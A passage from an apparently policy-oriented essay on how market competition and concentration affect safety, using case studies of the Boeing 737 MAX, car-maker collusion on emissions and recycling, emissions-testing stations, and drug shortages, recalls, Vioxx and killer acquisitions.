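The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. It expanded this system in 2005. At Boeing, these employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but the company paid them and controlled their careers.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in the MAX programme in which Boeing's authorised employees failed to report safety information to the FAA. At least four of these employees knew about the ten-second simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any reported it. In 2015 one asked whether a single sensor failure could set off MCAS. In 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but colleagues dismissed them and they never reached the FAA.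 In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure".

FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and the larger 787's lightning protection. Still, an internal FAA review in early 2019 found that Boeing had complied with the rules when it certified MCAS, which suggests a weakness in the rules as well as in their enforcement. The committee examined delegation only at Boeing, so its evidence doesn't show whether the same system worked better at other manufacturers.

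### Did rivalry with Airbus cause the haste?

The timing supports this explanation. In January 2011, Boeing had no firm plan to put new engines on the 737. It decided to do so when its most loyal large customer turned to Airbus. Afterwards, managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room and cut 2,000 hours of work testing the aircraft's electronics to save money.

However, Boeing rushed the decision to launch more than the design work that followed. It took more than five years from launch to certification, enough time to connect MCAS to the aircraft's existing second sensor. Rivalry is more strongly linked to the crashes through the training goal. Airlines could easily compare the cost of training pilots for two aircraft, but they couldn't see how MCAS behaved when a sensor failed. Competition for orders therefore rewarded savings on training much more than safer software, as the theory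 predicts when buyers can't observe safety. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing earned $12–15 million on each MAX, so the promise to Southwest put about 7–8% of that profit at risk.

Without competition from Airbus, American could not have forced Boeing to decide quickly in 2011, and Boeing might have designed a new jet or kept selling the old 737, which had a good safety record. But a monopolist would also have saved money by updating the 737 for $3 billion instead of designing a new jet for $10 billion. It would still have had a reason to play down MCAS to avoid simulator training, because airlines will pay more for an aircraft that costs less to introduce.

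This explanation also implies that a third maker would have added to the pressure. Some evidence supports this. Airbus launched the A320neo partly in response to the C Series, a new small jet from the Canadian company Bombardier. The history of the DC-10 is also consistent with it. In the late 1960s McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed raced to sell very similar wide-body jets, while Boeing was developing the 747. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the FAA accepted a voluntary fix instead of ordering one. Two years later a door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. As with the MAX, the regulator had been lenient about a known hazard, even though the market had more American manufacturers.

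Two cases count against rivalry as a full explanation. Boeing launched the 787, a new design, in 2004 without a comparable ultimatum from a customer, yet regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. Airbus competed with the 737 MAX for the same orders and sold its own re-engined aircraft without a similar disaster.

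Airbus had advantages unrelated to any greater concern for safety. The A320 was about twenty years newer than the 737 and stood higher off the ground, so larger engines fitted under its wings more easily. Its computerised flight controls already limited how far the nose could rise. Airbus had also moved first and could set its own timetable, while Boeing had to respond to an offer its customers already had. Airbus did not always behave well under the same rivalry either. In 2020 it agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle investigations by France, Britain and the United States, mainly into bribes that had helped it win business. Pressure to win orders may lead some firms to take risks with a design and others to break the law to make sales.

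### What the crashes cost Boeing

By January 2020, Boeing estimated that the crashes and grounding would cost it nearly $19 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and disrupted production. In 2019, cancellations and conversions exceeded new orders by 87 aircraft. In 2020, customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders, although the pandemic was a large part of the reason. Boeing also fell behind Airbus in deliveries.

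| Period | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |
| January–October 2026 | 524 | 621 | 46% |

If we count only these two firms, the HHI based on deliveries rose from 5,000 in 2018 to about 5,750 in 2019. The grounding caused that increase, so a researcher who didn't know the history could easily mistake an effect of the safety failure for its cause.

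Boeing's share price was $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash and $440 on 1 March 2019, nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The first crash evidently did no lasting damage to the price. By 2 December 2019 it was $355, down 19% from March, while the US stock market had risen about 10%. Across roughly 560 million shares, that fall cut Boeing's market value by about $48 billion.

That is far more than manufacturers lost in earlier crashes. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) uses stock prices to estimate that a fatal crash that raised doubts about an aircraft's structure cost its manufacturer $21.3 million on average. Even after inflation, Boeing's loss was hundreds of times larger. The comparison is rough because Chalk isolated the effect of each crash, while Boeing's share price over nine months also reflected other news. The MAX crashes also led to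 the grounding of Boeing's best-selling product for more than a year, which was not true of a typical crash in his study.

Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss, so market forces must also punish unsafe manufacturers. The MAX is weaker evidence for this view. Investors had no lasting reaction until the second crash, when governments grounded the fleet, and most of the $19 billion came from Boeing being unable to deliver aircraft. If regulators had let the MAX keep flying, Boeing would probably have lost much less.

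The legal penalties were smaller. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Of this, $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, which matched the prosecutors' estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A penalty equal to the gain deters a company only if the company is certain to be caught. If Boeing had expected an even chance of getting caught, it would have weighed an expected fine of about $122 million against savings of $244 million. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two pilots, the only individual prosecutors charged.

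### Did weak rivalry protect Boeing?

The opposing explanation is that Boeing had little to fear from a failure because its customers couldn't switch to another supplier and the FAA depended on it. Klein and Leffler's argument that future profits keep a firm careful depends on customers leaving after a failure, which concentration makes harder. If a disaster would cost a firm only a tenth of its future profits, its incentive to be careful is only a tenth as large as in their model.

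Most customers stayed with Boeing. In June 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. An airline that wanted A320neos instead would have had to wait years for them. But staying with Boeing doesn't prove that customers had no choice, since Boeing was probably offering steep discounts and a corrected MAX might be perfectly safe.

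The claim about influence over the FAA is harder to test. Since the merger, Boeing has been the only American maker of large jets, and a regulator may hesitate to ground the country's largest exporter. The documents show that FAA managers favoured Boeing, but not that they did so because it had no domestic rival. The FAA was also lenient with McDonnell Douglas in 1972, when there were three American manufacturers. Congress had also encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers, and other regulators, including Europe's, had accepted the FAA's approval of the MAX.

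On this account a monopoly would be worse than a duopoly, because a dissatisfied airline would have no alternative and a grounding would stop the entire supply of new aircraft. A third maker would help only if it could deliver soon, since one with a ten-year waiting list would put little more pressure on Boeing than Airbus does now. China's state-owned COMAC already sells a jet of similar size, the C919, but it builds few of them and Western regulators haven't certified it.

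Rivalry with Airbus better explains why Boeing chose the MAX and resisted simulator training, while customer lock-in better explains why the consequences for Boeing were limited. Both explanations can hold because the two companies compete fiercely for each order, and the winner then keeps the customer for years. A merger would weaken the rivalry and strengthen the lock-in, so it could make aircraft more or less safe overall.

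The 1997 merger may also have affected safety for reasons that have little to do with competition. Many former employees told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that executives focused on financial targets gradually displaced engineers. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas to become Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to run Boeing "like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing paid out $60.5 billion in dividends and share buybacks, about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. Higher profits may help a struggling airline maintain its planes, but Boeing clearly had money for precautions and still didn't pay for a safer design. However, employees looking back after a disaster may exaggerate how good things used to be, and other companies have cut costs without a merger.

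Records from a single company can show that a particular pressure affected a particular decision, as they do for the training goal and the airspeed check. They can't show how often duopolies produce unsafe aircraft, or whether a market with one or five manufacturers would have done better. The two crashes involved the same design flaw, so they are closer to one observation than two. Investigators searched Boeing's files because its aircraft had crashed. Nobody has searched Airbus's files in the same way, so similar compromises there may have gone unnoticed if they never caused an accident.

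### The door plug and Boeing's position in 2026

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an optional emergency exit. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had removed it to repair rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and that nobody had recorded the removal. In 2025 the board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and also criticised the FAA's inspections.

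This time Boeing was hurrying to build more aircraft for customers who were already waiting, not to respond to a new Airbus model. A long backlog can therefore be enough to create pressure to cut corners. In 2018, Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the same factory, had warned Boeing about production pressure there. When he pointed out that the military would stop work over such problems, a manager allegedly replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

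The FAA responded by limiting production to 38 MAX aircraft a month and didn't approve an increase to 42 until October 2025 (Rosenblatt, 2026, *Boeing deliveries increase as it addresses Max wiring issue*). Boeing also replaced its senior leadership. The limit was a stronger sanction than most fines because it reduced Boeing's revenue every month until the company satisfied the regulator. Airlines could not have imposed such a limit themselves without giving up their places in the queue for new aircraft.

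The door-plug accident also reopened the criminal case. In May 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the Justice Department and Boeing agreed that the company would spend $1.1 billion on fines, compensation and safety instead of being prosecuted. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 over the objections of victims' families. He wrote that he disagreed with the government's decision but lacked the authority to block it.

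By late 2026 Boeing had recovered much of its output but had not regained its lead over Airbus. It was still struggling to build 47 MAX aircraft a month reliably. *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (CAPA – Centre for Aviation, 2026) reports that Boeing aims to reach 52 a month in the second half of 2027. Boeing received 828 gross orders from January to October, compared with 1,376 for Airbus, according to AviationPros. It also planned to cut about 5% of its commercial workforce.

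Chinese airlines moved furthest towards Airbus. China kept the MAX grounded until 2023, and its major airlines have ordered or committed to about 700 Airbus jets since July 2022, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. Trade disputes with the United States probably influenced those orders as much as safety did. In 2026 China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft, its first large Boeing purchase in nearly a decade.

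## Car makers: rivalry over safety and agreements to limit it

The case for fewer AI developers partly assumes that a few firms that trust one another would use that trust to be careful. Car makers have had many opportunities to do this, because a handful of companies dominate most national car markets and meet regularly through trade associations. Antitrust authorities have accused them three times of using those contacts to do less about pollution or recycling, and the companies admitted it in two of those cases. But car makers have also competed hard to build cars that protect people in a crash.

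### The smog case of 1969

In the late 1960s vehicle exhaust caused about 60% of US air pollution, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, and the federal government had encouraged car makers to develop cleaner technology together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming that they had worked together to delay that technology. GM alone sold nearly half of the country's new cars. The department also listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but did not sue them.

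*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) set out the charge that car makers had conspired to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents on it. The alleged delay went back to 1953, and the companies had agreed in 1955 to share their patents. Patent sharing can spread a good invention quickly, but it also means that no company can get ahead by inventing something or needs to fear that a rival will.

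The companies had a motive to go slowly. Exhaust-cleaning devices made cars more expensive without making them better to drive. A 1960 California law also said the state would require such devices once officials had approved two, so a car maker that perfected one would have helped to impose a cost on itself. The car makers had said they would not be ready until the 1967 models, but after California approved four devices from outside suppliers in 1964, they fitted their own equipment to the 1966 models. This fits the allegation, although companies that had not been stalling might also have worked faster to meet a legal deadline.

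No court decided whether the conspiracy existed. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the government and the companies agreed on a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement reached without a trial. A judge approved it in October 1969. The decree prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

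The companies settled without admitting anything. States and cities objected to the settlement because a judgment or an admission would have helped them claim triple damages, but the companies refused to sign anything that included one. In later lawsuits, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue, according to a ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, and in 1976 an appeals court dismissed the suits of 22 states and many other plaintiffs. We therefore don't know how much sooner cars would have become cleaner if the companies had competed.

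### The German diesel agreement

The evidence in Europe is better because the companies admitted taking part. Many diesel cars remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A higher dose removes more but empties the tank sooner. A bigger tank lasts longer but costs more and takes up space.

According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. Together, tank size and refill distance limit how much pollution a car can remove from its exhaust. If a 16-litre tank has to last 16,000 km, for example, the car can use only one litre per 1,000 km on average, even if two litres would remove more pollution. The companies also exchanged their estimates of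 average AdBlue consumption.

The Commission's competition chief said that the companies had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required but had avoided competing on it. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen €502.4 million and BMW €372.8 million, as DieselNet reported. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the agreement. *The car emission cleaning cartel*, a commentary by the law firm Ashurst, notes that the Commission had never before treated an agreement to limit technical development as a cartel.

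Volkswagen and BMW settled, but both denied that the talks had any effect. Volkswagen said the companies' actual tanks were two to three times as big as those they had discussed, according to PBS's *EU fines German car makers 1 billion over emission collusion*. BMW also said its tanks were well above the agreed size. If so, the companies may not have carried out their agreement. The Commission called the conduct "by its very nature capable of restricting competition", which is a weaker claim than saying it made cars dirtier.

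The Commission did not object to the companies' common design for the AdBlue filler neck, which let drivers use any bottle or pump. It also accepted joint minimum quality requirements for parts, because each company remained free to demand more. These agreements made the technology easier to use or set minimum requirements, while the agreement on tanks discouraged companies from exceeding the legal standard. The same distinction matters for AI developers that want antitrust permission to discuss safety.

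### The recycling agreements

In April 2025 British and EU authorities announced fines for a longer agreement among more companies. European car makers must take back old cars for recycling free of charge, and must tell buyers how much of a new car can be recycled. The legal minimum is 85%. The companies agreed not to advertise a higher figure, even when they had achieved one. Their written agreement was meant to "avoid a competitive race", according to *Car industry settles competition law case*, published by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Several of the companies also agreed not to pay the firms that dismantled old cars.

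| Decision | Companies | Period of the conduct | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 (diesel exhaust) | BMW, Volkswagen group; Daimler immune | 2009–2014 | €875 million |
| CMA, 2025 (recycling) | BMW, Ford, Jaguar Land Rover, Mitsubishi, Nissan, Peugeot Citroen, Renault, Toyota, Vauxhall, Volkswagen and two trade bodies; Mercedes-Benz immune | 2002–2018 | £77.7 million |
| European Commission, 2025 (recycling) | 15 car makers and the European trade association; Mercedes-Benz immune | 2002–2017 | about €458 million |

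In Britain, Ford received the largest fine, £18.5 million, followed by Volkswagen with £14.8 million. The CMA made no finding on whether the agreements affected competition or customers. It said such conduct may reduce the incentive to invest in greener technology, which is plausible, since a company gains little from making a car 95% recyclable if it has agreed not to advertise this.

Economists usually expect collusion to be easier with fewer firms, because each can watch the others more closely. The recycling agreement lasted about fifteen years with as many as sixteen car makers, so collusion doesn't require a highly concentrated market. The European trade association chaired the meetings and intervened when a company broke the terms, which probably made up for the larger number of firms. Even so, a merger leaves fewer companies that could break an agreement or report it.

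Competition does not necessarily make cars cleaner. Volkswagen also fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and changed how the car behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The researchers measured competition by each company's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers. High emissions on the road don't always prove deliberate cheating, but the result makes sense because few buyers will pay extra for a car that emits less nitrogen oxide.

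### Crash tests and airbags

Buyers are much more willing to pay for crash protection, but they could not always tell which cars provided it. In 1956 Ford promoted seat belts and padded dashboards but lost ground to Chevrolet, which convinced much of the industry that safety didn't sell. GM offered airbags on some models in the mid-1970s but sold only about 10,000 cars with them.

Public crash tests made safety easier to compare. The US road-safety regulator began publishing results in 1979 and later turned them into star ratings. It ran the frontal test at 35 miles per hour, compared with 30 in the legal standard of the time. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a car had to absorb about 36% more energy than in the legal test. A car that met the legal standard could still score poorly, and buyers could see which rivals had scored better.

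The first European safety ratings, in 1997, show how quickly car makers could respond. Some had complained that the test was too severe for any car to earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 earned four within months. The Rover 100, an old design, got one star. Its sales collapsed, and Rover soon stopped making it.

Regulation played a larger part in the spread of airbags. In 1984 the US Transportation Department required car makers to phase in automatic protection for people in the front seats, starting with the 1987 models. Makers could choose airbags or cheaper seat belts that fastened themselves. Many drivers disliked the automatic belts. By 1990 Chrysler had made a driver's airbag standard on the cars it built in the United States and was advertising it heavily, and other makers followed. Congress required front airbags in all new cars only from the 1998 models, and by then most already had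 them.

Competition therefore seems to have sped up the spread of airbags, but only after the government had forced makers to offer some form of automatic protection. Regulators also paid for many of the tests that let makers compete on safety. The effect of concentration is harder to judge. Cars became safer as Japanese companies took sales from the three big American makers and the market became less concentrated, but new rules, better information and richer buyers could also explain the improvement. Safety ratings also reward only what the tests measure, so they did not expose defects such as GM's faulty ignition switch.

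### Inspection stations that compete to pass cars

The clearest evidence that competition can reduce safety comes from the garages that test cars after they are sold. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state licensed private garages, dealers and petrol stations to do the tests and fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. With prices fixed, stations competed on quality, as airlines did before 1978, but drivers whose cars polluted too much judged quality by whether their cars passed.

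An owner whose car fails its emissions test must pay for repairs, or spend at least $450 trying to fix it before the state grants a one-year exemption. The owner gets only a tiny share of the benefit of cleaner exhaust, since everyone breathes the air. The station wants to please the owner because repairs bring in much more than tests. Bennett and colleagues found that owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a station that had failed them. They cite annual service and repair costs of about $2,200 for one popular model, with gross margins of around 50%. If owners had all that work done where their cars were inspected, an 11-percentage-point lower chance of keeping a customer would cost the station about $120 a year, several times the test fee.

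The researchers measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles of each station, which averaged 1.6. After adjusting for mileage, age, make and model, year and neighbourhood, they found that each additional station raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, that is about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor raised the pass rate about three times as much as the average one, and the rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

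Several comparisons suggest that the stations were being lenient and didn't simply have cleaner cars to test:

- Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby.
- New stations, which must win customers quickly to survive, responded about four times as strongly to each competitor as established ones.
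- Owners of luxury cars seldom switch stations, and competition had no detectable effect on whether their cars passed.
- Mechanics can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes. The rules made this easier with cars from 2000 or earlier. Each competitor raised the pass rate of those cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones.

The comparison by age is the most useful for policy because it suggests that a stricter test can remove most of the effect of competition. It isn't conclusive, since newer cars also have fewer faults to hide. Oddly, pass rates for police cars and other fleets fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each station nearby, though without competition for these vehicles the rates should not have changed. Busy areas may be harder on vehicles, in which case the main estimate is too low, but the fleets may also differ in some other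 way. Bennett and colleagues warn that they cannot establish cause, because stations choose where to open.

The effect was also small compared with the amount of cheating, so giving every station a local monopoly would have left most of the cheating in place. Bennett and colleagues estimate that about 39,000 more tests over four years would have ended in failure if no station had had a competitor within 0.2 miles. That is roughly 2% of the failures recorded. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older test that was easier to manipulate, estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed.

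### Whether the customer gains from safety

Car makers competed to get better crash ratings and inspection stations competed to be lax, and both were giving their customers what they wanted. Suppose a precaution costs c, is worth g to the buyer and is worth e to everyone else. The precaution is worth taking whenever g + e is greater than c, but competition rewards a firm for providing it only if g is greater than c and the buyer can see the benefit. An airbag that costs $300 and is worth $500 to the buyer meets both conditions. An emissions repair that costs the owner $400, saves $20 in fuel and prevents $1,000 of harm to other people is worthwhile for society but not for the owner, so competing stations help the owner avoid it.

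Making a car safer for its occupants can also make it more dangerous to other people. A heavier car protects its occupants partly by hitting the other car harder. If two cars of equal weight collide head-on at 30 miles per hour and crumple together, each car's velocity changes by 30 miles per hour. If one weighs twice as much, both continue at 10 miles per hour in the direction the heavier car was travelling, so its velocity changes by 20 miles per hour and the lighter car's by 40. Buyers who want safety may therefore choose cars that put others in more danger, and makers will compete to sell them.

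Concentration gives a firm no reason to count harm to bystanders (e), including harm from pollution. An emissions-testing station without rivals nearby can fail a dirty car with less risk of losing the customer, who has nowhere convenient to go, but it gains nothing from the cleaner air. Its main reason to be honest is the risk of losing its licence. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

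## Drug makers: price competition, races and acquisitions

Patients want safe medicines as much as drivers want safe cars, but they have no equivalent of public crash tests for comparing manufacturers. Although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug may be sold, a hospital buying a vial of an approved cancer drug can't tell how carefully the factory filled it.

Makers of generics, which are copies of drugs no longer protected by patent, compete mainly on price. Makers of patented drugs for the same illness compete for prescriptions. Laboratories race to make a discovery first, and established firms sometimes buy a promising project before it can become a rival.

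### Generic injectables and shortages

The FDA approves a generic only if it has the same active ingredient as the original and works in the same way. Buyers therefore treat all approved versions as identical and choose the cheapest, so a firm that spends more to run a better factory can't charge more for its drugs. *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages* (2013), by Woodcock and Wosinska, who both worked at the FDA, blamed shortages on the "inability of the market to observe and reward quality".

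This problem is worst for sterile injectables. They go straight into the body, so their factories need costly equipment to keep out germs. Suppose a firm sells 10 million vials a year and earns 50 cents on each. A new $50 million filling line would use up ten years of profit, and hospitals wouldn't pay any more for the vials. The firm will probably keep the old line going until it breaks down or inspectors find contamination. The firm's supply then stops, and other makers seldom have enough spare capacity to make up the shortfall.

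By the FDA's count, 251 drugs went into shortage in 2011, and 73% of them were sterile injectables. The share was 80% in 2013, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *The quality improvement drive to address drug shortages*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Drug Shortages* (2017) cites an industry survey in which compliance, manufacturing and quality problems were together the most important cause of shortages. In 2019 a federal task force led by the FDA examined 163 drugs that had gone into shortage in 2013–2017 and linked 62% of the shortages to manufacturing or quality problems.

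The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists counted a record 323 active drug shortages in early 2024. The count had fallen to about 250 by mid-2025.

Many injectable drugs have only two or three makers, so this is not clearly a case against competition. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found serious failures at an Indian factory owned by Intas, which supplied about half of the cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, used in the United States. Intas stopped production, and in 2023 American cancer centres ran short of the drug. Margins were thin even though the market was concentrated, and one factory's failures affected patients across the country.

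Dependence on a few suppliers also weakens the regulator. Woodcock and Wosinska argued that the FDA sometimes has to be flexible with a firm to keep a necessary drug available, and that this may encourage firms to take more risks with quality.

Higher margins do seem to make drug supply more reliable. The economist Ali Yurukoglu studied a change in how much Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, paid for injectable drugs. He found that when margins were higher, manufacturers had more total capacity and shortages were less likely. But the higher margins came from Medicare's generous payments, not from mergers, and he noted that they may have worked partly by attracting more firms. It is unclear from his data whether the extra safety was worth the cost.

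Another remedy is to give buyers information about manufacturing quality. According to GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs*, Woodcock and Wosinska proposed that the FDA publish measures of it, much as cities grade restaurants. This would work only if hospitals were willing to pay more for a reliable supplier.

### Recalls under price competition

Shortages are evidence of factory failures, but leave open whether price competition makes the drugs themselves more dangerous. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) examines this question using data on 939 recalls by 64 firms from 2002 to 2014, according to the Mendoza College of Business. That is slightly more than one recall per firm per year.

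Firms that faced more competition from generics had more recalls for manufacturing defects that could kill patients or cause harm that treatment can reverse. Generic makers can't change a drug's design, but they have a lot of freedom in how they make it. Shah suggested to Drug Discovery and Development that generic makers may save money by hiring less experienced workers, servicing machines less often or buying cheaper ingredients.

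The same firms had fewer minor recalls, as the researchers explained in the interview *Pressure To Produce Cheaper Generics Linked to More Hazardous Drug Recalls*. If competition only made factories worse, minor recalls should have risen too. Managers have more discretion over minor recalls, and the researchers think competitive pressure leads some to avoid announcing them. A low recall count can therefore reflect either good manufacturing or a failure to announce recalls. Rose had the same difficulty with airlines' incident reports.

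The study is weaker evidence about concentration, because generic and branded manufacturers differ in more than the competition they face. Generic makers may use older factories or different suppliers, for example, and a merger between two of them would not change that.

### Vioxx and Celebrex

Makers of patented drugs have the high margins that generic makers lack. Their rivalry produced one of the worst drug-safety failures in recent decades.

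Vioxx and Celebrex were painkillers meant to harm the stomach less than older drugs such as naproxen. The FDA approved Celebrex, which Searle and Pfizer marketed together, on 31 December 1998, and Merck's Vioxx on 20 May 1999. Merck spent about $160 million on advertising Vioxx to American consumers in 2000, and by 2003 it was bringing in $2.5 billion a year.

In January 1999 Merck began a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or a high dose of Vioxx. By March 2000 Merck knew that the Vioxx patients had fewer serious stomach problems but more heart attacks. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published the results that November, with heart attacks in 0.4% of Vioxx patients and 0.1% of naproxen patients.

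The article left out three more heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group, which brought the count to 20, against 4 in the comparison group. In 2005 the journal's editors complained that at least two authors had known about the three heart attacks months before publication. The authors replied that these had occurred after a cut-off date set in advance. Merck had reported them to the FDA in 2000, but doctors who relied on the article didn't see them.

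Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, and the VIGOR trial alone couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain why there were 20 in the Vioxx group and only 4 in the naproxen group, while aspirin, which does protect the heart, prevents roughly a quarter.

In April 2001 Merck internally analyzed two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems and found about three times as many deaths on Vioxx as on placebo. Psaty and Kronmal, who studied company documents released in lawsuits, reported in 2008 that Merck had not given the FDA this analysis promptly. The figures Merck sent in July 2001 were based on a different method of counting and showed a smaller gap, with 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. That September the FDA warned Merck that its marketing played down the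 heart risk, but the warning information on the label did not change until April 2002.

Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, within about a week of learning that 46 patients on Vioxx in another trial had suffered heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck had started that trial to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Jüni and colleagues (2004) later combined the randomised trials and found that the evidence available by the end of 2000 already showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

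Three things could explain the delay: the race with Celebrex, the profit from the patent, and weak monitoring after approval.

The race to market explains the least, because Vioxx had already been on sale for ten months when Merck saw the VIGOR results. Rivalry still mattered, because a warning on Vioxx alone would have sent patients to Celebrex. It also encouraged both companies to present their stomach results favourably. The main published report on Celebrex covered only the first six months of trials that lasted a year or more, and the drug's advantage on serious ulcers disappeared in the full data. But a monopolist with $2.5 billion in annual sales would have had just as much to lose from admitting that its drug caused heart attacks.

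Profit is a better explanation, and it complicates Klein and Leffler's argument that future profits keep firms honest. Before launch, the prospect of years of sales gives a company good reason to look for hazards. Once the company suspects that a drug already on sale is dangerous, those sales give it a reason to doubt the evidence, because withdrawal ends the income at once while waiting only risks a larger loss later. In 2003, Vioxx brought in about $200 million a month. Merck settled most of the patients' lawsuits in 2007 for $4.85 billion, about two years of sales.

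Weak monitoring allowed Merck to wait. Heart attacks are common in the older people who took Vioxx, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient had one. Only a large trial or a study of medical records could reveal the pattern. Until Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 2007, the agency had little power to order a company to run a safety trial or change a label after approval.

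Having two similar drugs on the market also helped researchers separate the effect of Vioxx from the poor health of people who need strong painkillers. Graham's team compared Vioxx patients with Celebrex patients and found that the odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher on Vioxx. A trial found in December 2004 that Celebrex was also harmful at high doses, but it stayed on sale with a stronger warning. In 2016 a trial of about 24,000 patients found that moderate doses of Celebrex were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen.

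### Buying a rival's project to end it

An established firm can also avoid competition by buying a possible rival early. Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug whose uses include treating a rare form of infant seizures. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and didn't develop it. The Federal Trade Commission later accused Questcor of blocking a threat to its monopoly.

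To find out how common this is, *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 firms began between 1989 and 2010. Its database recorded work on each project, such as new trials or patent applications, regardless of who owned it. The paper counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same disease that worked by the same mechanism. Nearly a quarter of the purchased projects overlapped.

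They then compared overlapping purchases with others before and after the sale. In one version, which compared each project with its own past, an overlapping project was 23.4% less likely to show any development in a given year than one whose new owner had no competing drug. The chance was about 13% instead of 17.5%. The two groups had developed at similar rates before the sale, which suggests that buyers were not simply picking up projects that had already stalled.

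Other results support the view that buyers wanted to protect existing profits:

- The drop was concentrated in markets with few existing drugs. There, overlapping projects were 36% less likely to continue than other purchased ones, while in more crowded markets Cunningham and colleagues found no significant drop.
- The effect was larger when the seller had only one drug, so buyers were not just keeping the best of several projects.
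- Only 22% of the sellers' inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did produced fewer patents afterwards. This counts against the idea that buyers wanted the staff.
- Overlapping purchases clustered just below the price at which firms must notify competition authorities.

Of the projects that firms bought for slightly less than that threshold, 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those bought for slightly more. This large difference seems to rest on very few drugs, since the percentages and test statistics imply about two launches below the threshold and six above it.

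Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46–63 a year, were meant to end a rival project. The overall effect on society is uncertain, because the hope of selling to a large firm may encourage people to start new projects.

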